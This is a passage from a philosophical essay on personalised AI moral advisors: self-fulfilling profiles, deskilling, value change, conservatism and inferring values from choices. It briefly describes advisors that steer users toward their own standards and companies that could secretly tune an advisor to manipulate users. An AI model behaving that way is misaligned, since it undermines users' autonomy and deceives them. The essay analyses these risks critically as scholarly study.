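4. Her record now contains more choices of pay, some of which the advisor prompted, and the advisor treats them all as evidence of her values.
5. After years of long hours, most of her friends are colleagues and she has come to believe that her work matters most. The original description is now true.

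The record can mislead the advisor well before her values change. Suppose she no longer leans either way and would choose pay half the time on her own. She follows the advisor's recommendation automatically in one decision out of three and makes up her own mind in the rest. If the advisor always recommends pay, she will choose it in 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3 of cases. This matches the advisor's estimate of 67% from her twelve decisions, even though that estimate overstates how often she would choose pay on her own.

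Over a long run of such decisions, the advisor would stop recommending pay only if her own inclination to choose it fell below 25%, because 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/2. If it had started by recommending time, it would keep doing so until her own inclination towards pay rose above 75%. Between 25% and 75%, its advice depends on which option it recommended first.

The prophecy fulfils itself in Leuenberger's sense only if the accountant also comes to stand by these choices, and she might instead resent every late evening. A description can even provoke someone to change. *Technology, Personal Information, and Identity* describes a hypothetical person who works on being less egoistic after a device classifies them that way, because others disapprove of the trait. Flattering or unremarkable profiles may therefore do more to fix people's values than unflattering ones.

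One reply to Leuenberger is that friends, families and habits also make it hard for people to change. The accountant's manager may offer her the late shifts because she has always taken them, and her mother may still think of her as the ambitious one. In *The Intercepted Self* (2025), Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou describe the self as relational, meaning that people become who they are through other people, such as parents, friends and colleagues. The useful comparison is then between the advisor and whatever would otherwise have influenced the decision.

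That comparison does not always favour the advisor. Schiller and colleagues observe that a human assistant has their own position and circumstances, whereas an AI assistant works entirely within its user's. The accountant's friends change over the years, disagree about what she is like, and want things from her that don't suit her. A single advisor that she consults about everything gives her one picture of herself, which she may also find harder to argue with. *Technology, Personal Information, and Identity* points out that measured, apparently objective information constrains how people understand themselves, and "67%" sounds more like a measurement than her mother's opinion does.

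Leuenberger grants that recommendation systems need not calcify anyone. In theory, designers could build them to broaden users' horizons instead of maximising engagement by showing people what they already like. She adds that they don't work this way in practice. Her claim is about commercial platforms, and researchers have tested it by measuring whether recommendations narrow what people consume. An advisor that earned nothing from advertising would have less reason to maximise engagement, but it might still be too predictable. Schiller and colleagues quote a definition in which an assistant acts in line with its user's expectations by choosing actions that avoid surprising them. An assistant that met this standard might book the accountant's travel very well, but it would be unlikely to suggest a way of life she had never considered.

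### Losing the skill of choosing

Leuenberger also warns that someone who constantly uses AI to find music, a career or a political candidate might eventually forget how to do it unaided. *Taking Turing by Surprise?* (2018) had made a similar point about moral decisions. People who hand these decisions over take what the paper, borrowing from William James, calls a "moral holiday", and they may be unable to end it because their ability to make moral decisions has weakened from lack of use.

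Testing this claim would require a standard for choosing well, as well as data. Researchers could take the advisor away from people who had relied on it for a year and compare their decisions with those of similar people who had never used one. They could count how many relevant considerations each person notices, and ask some months later whether they still defend their decisions. These would be better measures than agreement with the advisor's predictions, since a user whose values have changed may have good reasons to depart from them.

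The effect probably depends on which part of a decision people hand over. Queloz thinks language models are already much better than humans at listing many considerations that might matter, and that such lists can remind people of something they had overlooked. An accountant who received a list would still have to weigh the items on it, and might get better at noticing such considerations. If the advisor told her to refuse the job, she would get very little practice. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, also consider the risk of deskilling and ask when moral advice makes people better. Part of their answer is that advice can improve people's motivation by inspiring them.

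Losing a skill may not matter if the replacement works better, as with calculators and mental arithmetic, but a personalised advisor still needs its user's judgements because it learns values from them. If the accountant stops making judgements, her record fills with the advisor's recommendations, and the advisor loses its evidence of how her values are changing. She also needs some skill to notice when the advisor is wrong about her. Leuenberger adds that people who subcontract these decisions give companies and governments power over their identities. If a company changed its advisor to suit its own interests, users who could no longer decide without the advisor would find it hard to stop using it.

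There is little direct evidence of lost skill. *Limitations of Computational Morality* says that studies of how moral advisors influence people "remain scarce". *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines real conversations with AI assistants, describes users who repeatedly sought approval for decisions about spending, dating and careers, with questions such as "is this okay". The assistant told them what they should do without asking what mattered to them, and they frequently adopted its standards. Some of these conversations ran to more than 200 exchanges. The users clearly relied on the assistant, but this doesn't show that they had lost a skill, because people who are already unsure of themselves are more likely to ask such questions.

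### Whose decision it is

Leuenberger would object to the accountant blindly following the advisor's recommendation even if none of these harms occurred. This would be so even if the advisor correctly predicted that the accountant would turn the job down after a week's thought and never regret it, and she lost no skill by relying on the prediction. Leuenberger argues that people choose through their actions what kind of person to be. She thinks they have a moral duty to do so freely and to take responsibility for the result, and she calls giving this up "a moral failure".

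This is true only if being the author of one's life matters apart from how well the life goes. Someone who cared only about wellbeing would see nothing wrong with skipping the week's thought. The existentialist version is also demanding, since it treats people as radically free even though temperament and upbringing may leave them with much less choice. Leuenberger's recommendations are milder. She accepts that AI can act as a mirror and suggest courses of action. She worries most about the most important decisions, and for films, music and books she proposes only that people put recommendations aside from time to time.

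Queloz reaches a similar conclusion without relying on Sartre. He argues that "What should I do?" can express two questions. A person may be asking which option the relevant considerations favour for someone in her position, which a friend or an AI model could answer for her. Or she may already know which option they favour and be asking herself whether to choose it. The accountant might agree that every consideration favours refusing the job, still badly want to take it, and wonder what she should do. More information about the considerations would not help her.

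Queloz argues that a user of a personalised advisor still has to make decisions. He allows that a model fine-tuned on her values could predict which considerations she would find relevant, reflect her judgements back to her and help her be more consistent. But he holds that she must judge for herself what is most important to her in a given situation, and that the model can at most predict that judgement. Even if she made it a rule to do whatever the advisor recommended, she would still have to decide when and how to do it.

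That last reply is a large concession, because someone who decides only when and how to carry out her advisor's recommendations is hardly running her own life. Queloz's distinction shows that nobody can hand over every decision, but not that it would be wrong to hand over most of them. To show that, he needs the further claim that some decisions should be true to who the person is as well as to the relevant considerations. His example is a choice between careers in philosophy and consulting that are on a par in Chang's sense, even when the person has all the information. Chang thinks the person creates a reason for one career by committing to it. Queloz suggests that she can also discover something about herself by deciding, and that only she can make this discovery.

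It is not obvious why nobody else could make this discovery. Queloz says that what the person discovers may have been fully formed before she started deliberating, or may take shape only as she deliberates. If it was already formed, an old friend might have known for years that she would choose philosophy, and an advisor might know it too. If it takes shape only through deliberation, an advisor has nothing to find beforehand, and a person who skipped the deliberation would never form the view that was supposed to be hers. Queloz's argument is much more convincing for decisions where the view forms during deliberation.

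Supporters can also reply that users are free to refuse advice. If the accountant reads the recommendation and then makes up her own mind, the decision is hers. But people may not know how much the advice has influenced them. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023) found that ChatGPT gave contradictory advice on the same moral issue, yet still influenced what users judged to be right. Users underestimated this influence and adopted ChatGPT's arbitrary stance as their own. The experiment used an early version of ChatGPT and a stock dilemma about a runaway trolley, so the effect may be weaker when people are deciding about their own lives. Lang proposes co-reasoning, in which user and advisor give each other reasons, partly to guard against such influence.

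### Values that may not form a system

Queloz accepts that people would have to decide for themselves even if all their values fitted together, but he thinks that conflicts between values give them more to decide. His article begins with a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that true statements form a connected web. If they do, a language model could in principle work out what its training data omit or get wrong. Queloz calls a body of truths systematic if it is consistent (free of contradictions) and coherent (its members support one another, so that some can be inferred from others). Geography is systematic, so anyone who knows that New York is east of San Francisco can infer that San Francisco is west of New York.

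Value pluralists, such as Isaiah Berlin and Bernard Williams, doubt that truths about value fit together like this. They hold that there are many distinct values, that some conflict, and that no common unit measures what people gain and lose by trading one for another. Loyalty and honesty can make conflicting demands that are both real, whereas at least one of two conflicting beliefs about geography must be false. The person has to judge which demand matters more in the situation, and even if she judges correctly, she may regret what she gave up or owe someone an apology.

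If pluralists are right, the accountant's past judgements don't fix her next one. Suppose she once put honesty before loyalty by refusing to approve a friend's inflated expenses. Now a colleague asks her not to tell their manager about an illness. She could keep quiet without contradicting her earlier judgement. Savulescu and Maslen's scheme keeps the weights of her values the same, so it can allow for this only if the two acts uphold honesty or loyalty to different degrees. A simple fitted model likewise treats an evening at home as worth the same amount of pay in every decision. A pluralist could accept such weights as a summary of the accountant's past judgements, but would deny that they commit her to anything.

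Some models explicitly represent conflicts between values. Queloz discusses one of these, Kaleido, trained on 218,000 examples of values, rights and duties in 31,000 described situations. Kaleido lists considerations for and against an action and scores the relevance of each from 0 to 1. GPT-4 generated the training data, so the scores mainly reflect how likely GPT-4 was to mention a consideration in that situation. Fine-tuning on one user's values could bring the scores closer to that user's views, but Queloz thinks they still would not settle which consideration was most important to the user on a particular occasion.

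His argument depends on pluralism, which many philosophers reject. Utilitarians treat apparent conflicts as trade-offs within a single value, and Kantians hold that genuine moral obligations never conflict. Truths about value also differ from truths about a person. However badly the accountant's values conflict, the fact that she has usually put honesty first is consistent with every other fact about her. An advisor could use such patterns to predict her choices without assuming that her values form a system.

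Queloz therefore gives a good reason to doubt that a person's past judgements determine their next one, but past judgements may still predict it fairly well. The predictions are probably least accurate when the options are on a par, as the inconsistent answers about kidney patients suggest.

### Whether generic advisors would be better

According to Queloz's reply, *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors* (2025), Leuenberger draws on his article in her commentary to argue that the personal nature of deliberation counts against personalised advisors and in favour of generic ones. This is surprising, since personalised advice seems to take the individual more seriously.

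Her earlier chapter suggests an explanation. A utilitarian advisor might tell the accountant to take the job and give the extra money away. This advice makes no claim about who the accountant is, so she can easily treat it as one opinion among others and ask whether she agrees. A personalised advisor tells her that someone with her values would turn the job down. This answer seems to include her own judgement, and she can reject it only by disputing a description of herself. The description may also change her, as in the self-fulfilling prophecy.

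Queloz agrees that the lack of system among values counts against personalising moral advisors, but argues that it also limits generic ones. His original article suggests that developers can't rely on a general theory to find the right answer to every dilemma if values don't fit together, and that advice about what anyone should do would still leave the accountant to decide what she herself should do.

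Generic advisors can also keep people as they are. If a user had come to accept utilitarianism, Lang's Benthamite advisor might answer her doubts before she had explored them. Whether a generic advisor would leave her freer to change than a personalised one depends partly on the empirical question of whether people find it easier to resist a doctrine or a description of themselves.

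## How an advisor should respond when a user's values change

When a user disputes a personalised advisor's description of her, the advisor faces Lang's Anchoring Problem. It can "drop anchor" by preserving the values she started with, or "chase the horizon" by adjusting to whatever values and aspirations she holds at the moment. Lang rejects both as general policies.

### The lapsed vegetarian

In Lang's example, a user staying with a generous host is offered meat and asks her advisor whether to eat it. The advisor models her present self as a lapsed vegetarian and her aspirational self as a strict one, and it recommends declining to narrow the gap between them. She answers that she doesn't identify with the person it describes. She is denying that strict vegetarianism is her aspiration, not asking the advisor to put her present wishes ahead of her aspirations.

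If neither has misunderstood the other, Lang sees three possible explanations, illustrated here with invented details:

1. The model was wrong. She ate no meat for two years because she shared a kitchen with a vegetarian, and the advisor mistook this for a conviction. It should correct its models.
2. Her values have changed. She used to think that eating animals was wrong, but now thinks it acceptable if they have lived well. The advisor should update its models.
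3. She is excusing a lapse. She still thinks it wrong, badly wants the dish, and finds it easier to disown the conviction than to admit acting against it. The advisor should keep its models and help her live up to them, for instance by reminding her why she cared.

If the user says she has "never" objected to eating meat, that suggests an error in the model, whereas saying she "no longer" objects suggests a change of values. But Lang points out that a user who is excusing a lapse will make one of the same two claims, either insincerely or because she is mistaken about herself. And if people remember their past in self-serving ways, as Giubilini and colleagues argue, a user who has changed her mind may say "never" because she sincerely believes she always thought as she does now.

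If a user who used to avoid meat began eating it, an advisor that always held to her old values would treat every meal of meat as a lapse and dismiss her denials as excuses. Nothing she said or did would count as evidence that her values had changed, so the advisor would never correct a mistake in its first description of her.

In Lang's view, an advisor that always followed a user's new values would indulge weakness and whims. It would also make the gap between who she is and who she aspires to be meaningless, because she could close it at any time by disowning the aspiration. For example, if she gave up vegetarianism at dinner and took it up again at breakfast, the advisor would agree with her both times.

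Even a careful judge would sometimes find it hard to tell why a user's values changed. Giubilini and Savulescu imagine a utilitarian who rejects the theory for a milder one after his advisor shows him how much it demands. He may have learned something about morality, or discovered that he was never a thorough utilitarian, in which case the advisor's model was wrong. Or he may still believe the theory and want to avoid giving his money away. Lang is suspicious of the step from "I find this intolerably hard" to "this is too demanding", because living up to one's values often feels intolerable at the time. But the user could say the same words in all three cases, so the advisor couldn't tell from them which explanation was right.

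### Lapses and aspirations

To tell lapses from changes in values, Lang uses a theory by the philosopher Agnes Callard, who distinguishes two kinds of conflict. In an extrinsic conflict, circumstances prevent someone from having two things that she can value together. A visitor with one day in a town may have to choose between a hike and a concert, but loving mountains doesn't stop her loving Beethoven. In an intrinsic conflict, the desires oppose each other directly. A vegetarian may believe that the pleasure of eating meat shouldn't count at all, and still feel its pull. She can't settle the matter by weighing the pleasure against the wrong of eating meat, because her two points of view disagree about whether the pleasure has any weight.

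Callard calls the point of view that a person endorses on reflection "dominant" and the one that conflicts with it "subordinate". Someone who lapses can truthfully say that she knows better, but she acts on a reason from her subordinate view. An aspirant tries to end the conflict by grasping the new value more fully. Callard calls her reasons "proleptic" because one side of them makes sense to her now, while she will fully see the other only if she becomes the person she hopes to be. A beginner might go to concerts because a friend admires the composer, hoping one day to go for the music itself.

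Lang's advisor would first determine which kind of conflict the user has, and would look for a lapse only if the conflict was intrinsic. It would support the dominant view by default, because the user has endorsed it and has often held it for a long time. If the user felt she had betrayed herself, the advisor would count that as evidence of a lapse, whereas feeling estranged from the old value would be evidence that she had given it up.

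Lang admits there are exceptions. Huckleberry Finn lies to slave hunters to protect Jim, who has escaped from slavery, and feels guilty because he believes he is doing wrong. His conduct expresses the better value, though he doesn't yet endorse or understand it. An advisor that backed his dominant view and took his guilt as a sign that he had lied out of weakness would have helped the slave hunters.

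The rule about intrinsic conflict also looks too narrow. The accountant who accepts overtime against her better judgement seems to lapse, even though the two values involved, pay and time with her children, are compatible. An advisor that followed the rule would miss this, unless her conflict is intrinsic after all.

### Whether to become a parent

Some choices change the values by which a person would judge them. Suppose the accountant had asked for advice at thirty-one, before she had children, when she had a record of putting work first and only occasionally wanted a child. The work of Callard, L. A. Paul, Ruth Chang and Richard Pettigrew suggests four responses.

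Paul considers becoming a parent a transformative experience. The accountant can't fully imagine it beforehand, and it will change what she cares about. In *Uncomfortable Decisions*, Bloom and Paul illustrate the problem of changing values with a person who must choose between becoming a dentist and becoming a pianist. Whichever she becomes, she will be glad she didn't choose the other. As a dentist, she might rate her happiness at +4. As a pianist, she might rate it at +2 but call her life much more satisfying. These ratings wouldn't show which was the better future self for the person choosing. The accountant, too, might end up glad of whichever decision she makes.

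Bloom and Paul disagree about how much an AI system could help. They imagine an economist with a job offer who asks the system to work out which jobs similar people have liked most. Both think she should make the final decision herself. Bloom expects people would be comfortable using the results if the final decision remained theirs. Paul is sceptical because she thinks an authentic choice requires the person to imagine each life for herself, and that knowing parenthood made, say, 65% of people happier can't replace this.

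An advisor that followed Paul's view could pass on what other parents report, but would not base a recommendation on it. But her standard may be impossible to meet, since she holds that someone without children cannot fully imagine having them. The accountant could then ignore the statistics and still have no better way to decide.

On Callard's account, a user's occasional wish for a child could be a sign of a proleptic reason, so an advisor might suggest that she look after a friend's baby for a weekend or spend time with new parents. It would not treat her faint enthusiasm as proof that she didn't want a child, because aspirants begin with a weak grasp of the value they aspire to. This approach favours change, though. Someone who practises seeing the value of parenthood may come to see it partly because she is practising, and the advisor would have given her no similar help in seeing the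 value of a life without children.

On Chang's account, the two lives may be on a par, meaning that neither is better but they are not equal. A small improvement to one, such as an extra week of parental leave, would make it better than the other if they were equal, but not if they are on a par. If they are on a par, the advisor should leave the commitment to the accountant, since her record of putting work first would not settle which life to choose. But an advisor might struggle to distinguish parity from ignorance. On Paul's account, the accountant is undecided because she can't know what parenthood would be like, while on Chang's she could be undecided even if she knew.

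Pettigrew's proposal amounts to taking a weighted average of the utilities that past, present and future selves assign to each option. Suppose the accountant's selves give the options these invented ratings out of 10, with each future self rating only the life she has led.

| | Past self | Present self | Future self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having a child | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Remaining childless | 8 | 6 | 6 |

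With weights of 0.1 for the past self, 0.3 for the present self and 0.6 for the future self, having a child scores 0.2 + 1.5 + 5.4 = 7.1, and remaining childless scores 0.8 + 1.8 + 3.6 = 6.2. If the past self's weight rises to 0.3 and the future self's falls to 0.4, the scores become 5.7 and 6.6, and the recommendation reverses. With the present self's weight fixed at 0.3, the recommendation changes when the past self's weight passes 0.2.

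The answer therefore depends on weights that the accountant's record doesn't contain. The calculation also assumes that a mother's 9 and a childless woman's 6 measure the same thing, which Paul's dentist and pianist give reason to doubt. But it usefully makes conservatism visible, because a developer who favoured past selves would have to say by how much.

### The case for keeping existing values

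Lang notes that there may be some reason to conserve existing values over new ones that might replace them, but doesn't discuss it. Such a reason would help explain why past selves should have any weight. In *Rescuing conservatism*, G. A. Cohen (2011) gives the best-known defence of a similar bias, towards keeping what is valuable even when something more valuable could replace it.

Cohen's main idea is that people should care about particular valuable things, and not only the value in them. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, quotes his example of someone who happily destroys a fine statue to produce a slightly better one, and so treats the original as a mere container of beauty. A review of Cohen's collected essays, *Finding Oneself in the Other* (Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews), describes his two other considerations, that a thing can matter to people because of their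 relationship with it and that some things should be accepted as given instead of reshaped.

This bias is not absolute. Cohen declined to say how much weight it should have against other considerations, and Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, partly disputes that refusal. An advisor would need some weight to work with, so its developer would have to specify one.

People who want only to maximise value can also explain many of Cohen's cases. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (Sass, 2021) suggests that they can treat a thing's historical significance as part of its value. The new statue, with no history, may then be worth less overall than the old one. The same reasoning could favour a thirty-year friendship over a new, slightly more enjoyable one without any bias towards what exists.

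Cohen's argument applies more easily to the things a person values than to her values. Suppose a woman who has played the cello for twenty years considers giving it up for painting, which she might come to love slightly more. Her life as a cellist is something valuable that already exists, so she has some reason to keep it. But if she has already stopped loving the cello, an advisor that pressed her to continue would be protecting an attitude, her past love of it. Cohen's argument covers attitudes only if they are valuable in themselves, as loyalty to a friend might be, so it would not cover the convictions of Lang's eugenicist.

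Whether the user's values have already changed also matters. Nebel objects that Cohen's principle protects whatever valuable thing exists now, even if it has just replaced something people loved more. If All Souls, Cohen's Oxford college, had become a Christian rock record label with some value of its own, the principle would give a reason to keep the label and none to restore the college. Applied to values, it would count against a change the user was still considering, but would protect her new values once she had changed. It therefore gives an advisor no reason to hold her to values she has really abandoned, but it doesn't help the advisor find out whether she has abandoned them.

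Other versions of the argument lead to similar results. Nebel discusses Samuel Scheffler's view that people have reason to preserve valuable things that they value. That reason disappears if they stop valuing them, and Nebel thinks it implausible that anyone should stay loyal for ever to what they first valued. Nebel's own view is that we should preserve things worth caring about for their own sake when preservation is good for those things. It is less clear that a conviction can fare well or badly in the way a person or a friendship can. An advisor that followed Nebel would therefore probably have to assess whether the change was good for the user.

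Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, gives a version that extends better to values. People become attached to the things that make up their lives, and breaking these attachments is painful. Someone who always looks for improvements, even if she keeps finding them, may also be less happy than someone content with what she has. Quigley thinks loyalty to something lost fades gradually, which suggests that an advisor should give a disowned value some weight at first and less over time. The argument also counts against an advisor that always tries to close the gap between its user and her aspirational self, because she might sometimes do better to stay as she is.

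Another argument for conservatism is that commitments are worth having partly because they last through periods when people don't feel like keeping them. Someone caring for a sick husband could lose much of what matters to her if her advisor revised its view of her aspirations after every bad night. People also say things in anger or exhaustion that they take back within a week. An advisor that waited a week before updating would protect them from acting on a passing mood.

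These considerations support delay more than refusal. Lang sees people's freedom to rewrite their wills and divorce their spouses as a sign that we accept changes of values as real. A promise can still bind someone whose values have changed, so an advisor could remind her of it without insisting that she is the same person who made it.

### Co-reasoning and the burden of proof

Lang's answer to the Anchoring Problem is co-reasoning, in which the advisor and user exchange reasons. The advisor can compare patterns of behaviour over time, while the user can introspect and draw on experience of a life that the advisor can't observe. If the advisor doubts what the user says, it must explain why, and the explanation must match how it actually arrived at the doubt. Lang acknowledges that this is difficult for language models.

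With the disillusioned utilitarian, the advisor might begin by asking whether he used to believe the theory, and what he thought and felt when it implied that he should give away his spare money. It would ask why the theory now seems wrong to him. It might also ask whether he had ever lived up to an aspiration that seemed too demanding, and what makes this one different. It might then conclude that he now accepts only a duty to prevent serious harm at little cost to himself, or that he was never a utilitarian. If the evidence supported neither conclusion, it would leave its models unchanged and wait for more evidence.

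The advisor can readily accept a change in the user's values that is minor and clearly motivated, but may ask for much more evidence if the change is abrupt, significant and poorly explained. The user has to show that her values have changed, not that the new ones are right. If the advisor isn't convinced, it can only refuse to revise its models, and can't veto her decisions.

Lang thinks a co-reasoning advisor also avoids Queloz's objection that a personalised model tries to predict what the user has to decide. In Lang's view, the objection applies only to advisors that dictate what their users aspire to or should do. Deliberation can't resolve the intrinsic conflicts Callard describes, so a co-reasoning advisor would still leave those decisions to the user.

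But requiring a user to explain a change in her values does favour the old ones, since she never has to defend values she keeps. If she fails to explain the change, the advisor goes on steering her towards her old values. Whether this is a fault depends on how well explanations distinguish real changes from excuses.

Suppose 100 users say they have given up vegetarianism, of whom 40 have really changed their values and 60 are excusing a lapse. If the advisor asks for an explanation, 20% of those making excuses convince it that they have changed. The table compares the mistakes the advisor would make, again using invented figures.

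| Policy | Real changes rejected | Excuses accepted | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always hold to the old values | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Always follow the new values | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Ask for an explanation, which 50% of changed users can give | 20 | 12 | 32 |
| Ask for an explanation, which 20% of changed users can give | 32 | 12 | 44 |

Asking users to explain an apparent change in their values works best if people who have changed can explain themselves much better than people making excuses. If both are equally convincing, asking produces more mistakes than never accepting a change. Counting mistakes also treats them all as equally bad, although holding someone to a faith she has lost may be much worse than letting her off a diet.

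Lang's own sources suggest that users will often struggle to explain their most important changes. Callard's aspirants act for reasons they don't yet fully grasp, so they can't fully state them. Lang accepts that a transformative experience can justify a radical revision, which would let a new mother point to the birth of her child. Someone who suddenly finds that her legal career means nothing to her may have no such event to cite, and she could well be less convincing than a fluent lawyer who is making excuses.

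The burden may also be too light for gradual changes. Advertising or a controlling partner could alter someone's values in steps too small to prompt questions from the advisor. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) calls for models of value that distinguish changes a person would endorse on reflection from drift caused by pressure or manipulation. Choices alone don't reveal the difference, as with the accountant's overtime, so an advisor would need to ask about slow changes as well as sudden ones.

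When a user can't yet explain a change, an advisor that leaves the models unchanged favours the old values by default. A fairer advisor would keep both possibilities open. It could tell the vegetarian what each set of values implies for tonight's dinner, admit that it doesn't know which she now holds, and suggest that she live by her new view for a month. Her reactions would provide evidence that she couldn't have put into words beforehand. Such a trial would work for changes that are easy to reverse, but not for the accountant's decision about parenthood.

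### Who controls the advisor

Lang's first article treats interference with a user's values mainly as a matter of degree. Someone who consults the advisor constantly, trusts it automatically and sees few other people is at greater risk than someone who uses it now and then. Lang suggests that advisors keep to text and state facts in a way that biases the user as little as possible, unless the user prefers something else.

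Queloz (2025), in *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas*, thinks this underestimates the danger posed by the people who control the advisor. The paper draws on the political theorist Judith Shklar's "liberalism of fear", which puts preventing the worst evils before achieving the greatest good. Here, the evil is that powerful companies or governments could use personalised advisors to manipulate their users.

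In *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, Lang (2025) replies that a properly designed advisor would take in information only from its user. The advisor could then expose her to outside influence only through the assumptions its developers build in, such as rules of logic, standards of evidence and a theory of how values change. Lang suggests that developers might disclose some of these assumptions, for instance by advertising an advisor as "Callardian".

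Lang treats compliance by companies and states as a separate problem and concedes that it would be hard to verify. But compliance was much of Queloz's worry. A company could change how its advisor works without giving it any new information about the user. A company that earned money from meat producers could lower the burden of proof for users who disown vegetarianism and raise it for those who take it up. Each conversation might still look like a fair exchange of reasons.

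In the first article, Lang also argues that many personal advisors would be less dangerous than one central system. Lang cites *The philosophic turn for AI agents* (Koralus, 2025), which warns that externally controlled decision support can compromise people's autonomy. Having many advisors reduces the danger only if they are independent, because advisors with the same theory of value change would tend to make the same mistakes.

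Queloz also doubts that advisor and user could reason as equals. In a passage that Lang quotes, he imagines an advisor telling its user that she felt differently on 132 earlier occasions and that her present view is an outlier. Such a record wouldn't prove the advisor right, but she would find it hard to argue with. Lang agrees, and thinks strong evidence should be hard to resist. If thirty close friends and relatives told the user the same thing, or she found the pattern in her own diary, she ought to take it seriously.

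The comparison with friends is weaker than it looks, because thirty people each remember her separately, whereas a single system selected and classified all 132 occasions, and its own earlier advice may have prompted some of them. The occasions also came before the alleged change. They are good evidence that she used to hold the value, and long constancy may make a sudden change less likely, but anyone who changes her mind after years of constancy has a record like this. To find out whether she has changed, the advisor needs evidence from after the alleged change, and at first that may be little more than her own statement.

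Queloz's remaining objection is that personalised advisors could lead users to treat injustices as personal projects. An advisor might help an accountant manage her time when the real problem is her firm's policy of expecting every parent to work until eight. Lang answers that this depends on the user's values, since someone with political aspirations could use co-reasoning to expand her political awareness. That reply applies to people who already see their problems as political. If someone has never thought of her working hours that way, the advisor has no political aspiration to work with and may leave her view of them unchanged.

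Queloz proposes three constraints on personalised advisors. Preventing domination should come first, the public should be able to contest the norms by which advisors operate, and advisors should recognise civic burdens that no one can avoid through personalisation. Lang accepts the first two, with reservations about how far democratic control should go. He rejects the third because an advisor that pressed political beliefs or aspirations on its user would no longer be personalised.

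## Mathematical models of learning from past choices

Lang's advisor questions its users partly because their records don't show whether they have lapsed or changed their minds. A longer record alone wouldn't solve this problem, because even a complete record of how someone would act in every possible situation fits any set of values, unless the observer also assumes something about how that person makes mistakes.

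### What choices cannot reveal

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function gives a number to each action in each situation and represents what the person wants. The planner turns those wants into behaviour and includes all her biases, weaknesses and errors. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both parts from it.

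Suppose the accountant accepts overtime whenever her manager offers it. Two descriptions fit:

- She values pay above free evenings, and always chooses what she values more.
- She values free evenings above pay, and always chooses what she values less.

The second description predicts exactly the same choices as the first, so further records of her overtime could never rule it out, however perverse it sounds. Any behaviour is compatible with any values, because one can always imagine a planner that would produce that behaviour regardless of what the person values. The logit formula avoids the reversal only by assuming that people usually choose what they value more. Without that assumption, the log-odds of 0.69 in favour of pay could equally mean that the accountant values time more, by the same margin, and tends to choose what she values less.

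Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest theory that fits the data, as scientists often do, doesn't help to infer a person's values from her choices. They measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it, and find that some of the simplest descriptions are uninformative. For example, one description is that the accountant wants nothing and just behaves as she does, and another is that she always wants to do whatever she is doing. A description that people would find reasonable has to include her particular biases, such as how much an irrelevant number affects the price she would pay for chocolate, and why it affects her less for wine. Such a description therefore probably needs a longer program, though Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture this rather than prove it.

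In one of their examples, Alice and Bob are playing poker. Alice has a strong hand that Bob could beat only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls instead of folding. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the better hand. She could therefore make the same call whether she wanted to win or to lose.

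In practice, Alice's friends could probably tell which it was by watching her play a hand in which she knew Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but point out that her friends would be relying on many assumptions about how people pursue what they want. They call these "normative assumptions", because they concern what counts as a sensible choice or a mistake, and argue that nobody can derive them from behaviour alone. The developer of a personalised advisor therefore has to supply them.

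### Assumptions that make an inference possible

The logit formula treats mistakes as random, so it works badly when they follow a pattern. If the accountant gives in to her manager and stays late every Thursday, a model fitted with the formula will count fifty lapses a year as strong evidence that she likes working late. A developer could instead assume a particular bias, such as giving too much weight to immediate results. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work that estimates such biases and the person's preferences together.

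Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model the conflict between impulse and considered judgement. They imagine a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

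In one model, a user of an online platform has two decision-makers, called system 1 and system 2. System 1 is impulsive. If an item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to stop. System 2 is thoughtful. It decides whether to visit the platform, but it can decide to leave only when an item doesn't appeal to system 1. System 2 benefits from only a limited number of items, and staying on the platform takes time that the user could have spent on something else.

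To see what this does to inference, suppose that someone's system 2 wants to watch ten short videos on average. Each of these is worth 1.5 to her, and the time it takes would be worth 1 elsewhere. If system 1 plays no part, she watches ten and gains 10 × 0.5 = 5. The platform could then change its videos in either of two ways:

| Change to the videos | Average number watched | Net gain to system 2 |
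|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 5 |
| More worthwhile, so that system 2 wants 14 | 14 | 7 |
| More gripping, so that 80% of them trigger system 1 | 14 | 1 |

The gripping videos make her watch four more after she has had enough, and each one leaves her worse off by 1. A platform that counted only the videos watched would record the same increase in both cases. If the share of gripping videos rose above about 83%, a visit would leave her worse off overall, and system 2 would stop visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why some of a platform's heaviest users suddenly quit.

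An advisor could make the same mistake about an accountant who answers work emails until eleven at night. The emails may show devotion to her job, or only that she finds it hard to put her phone down. Kleinberg and colleagues can say which users are worse off because they assume that system 2's preferences are the person's actual ones. They suggest that platforms combine a model like theirs with other data, even in small amounts. For the accountant, it might be enough to ask her the next morning whether the evening was well spent. They also note that people differ in what tempts them, which is a reason to fit the model to each person separately.

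Favouring deliberate reasoning (system 2) over impulse is a normative assumption, and it can make an advisor conservative. If a new value first appears as an impulse, as when Huckleberry Finn protects Jim from slave catchers despite believing this is wrong, the advisor will treat it as an error.

Asking the user about her values still requires assumptions, because what she says is also behaviour, and she may be insincere or mistaken about herself. Armstrong and Mindermann mention research in which people's assessments of their own values varied with details as trivial as the order of the questions. Lang's co-reasoning therefore rests on assumptions about when to believe people's explanations, though these may be more plausible than the assumption that people choose what they value.

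### An assistant that pulls its user back

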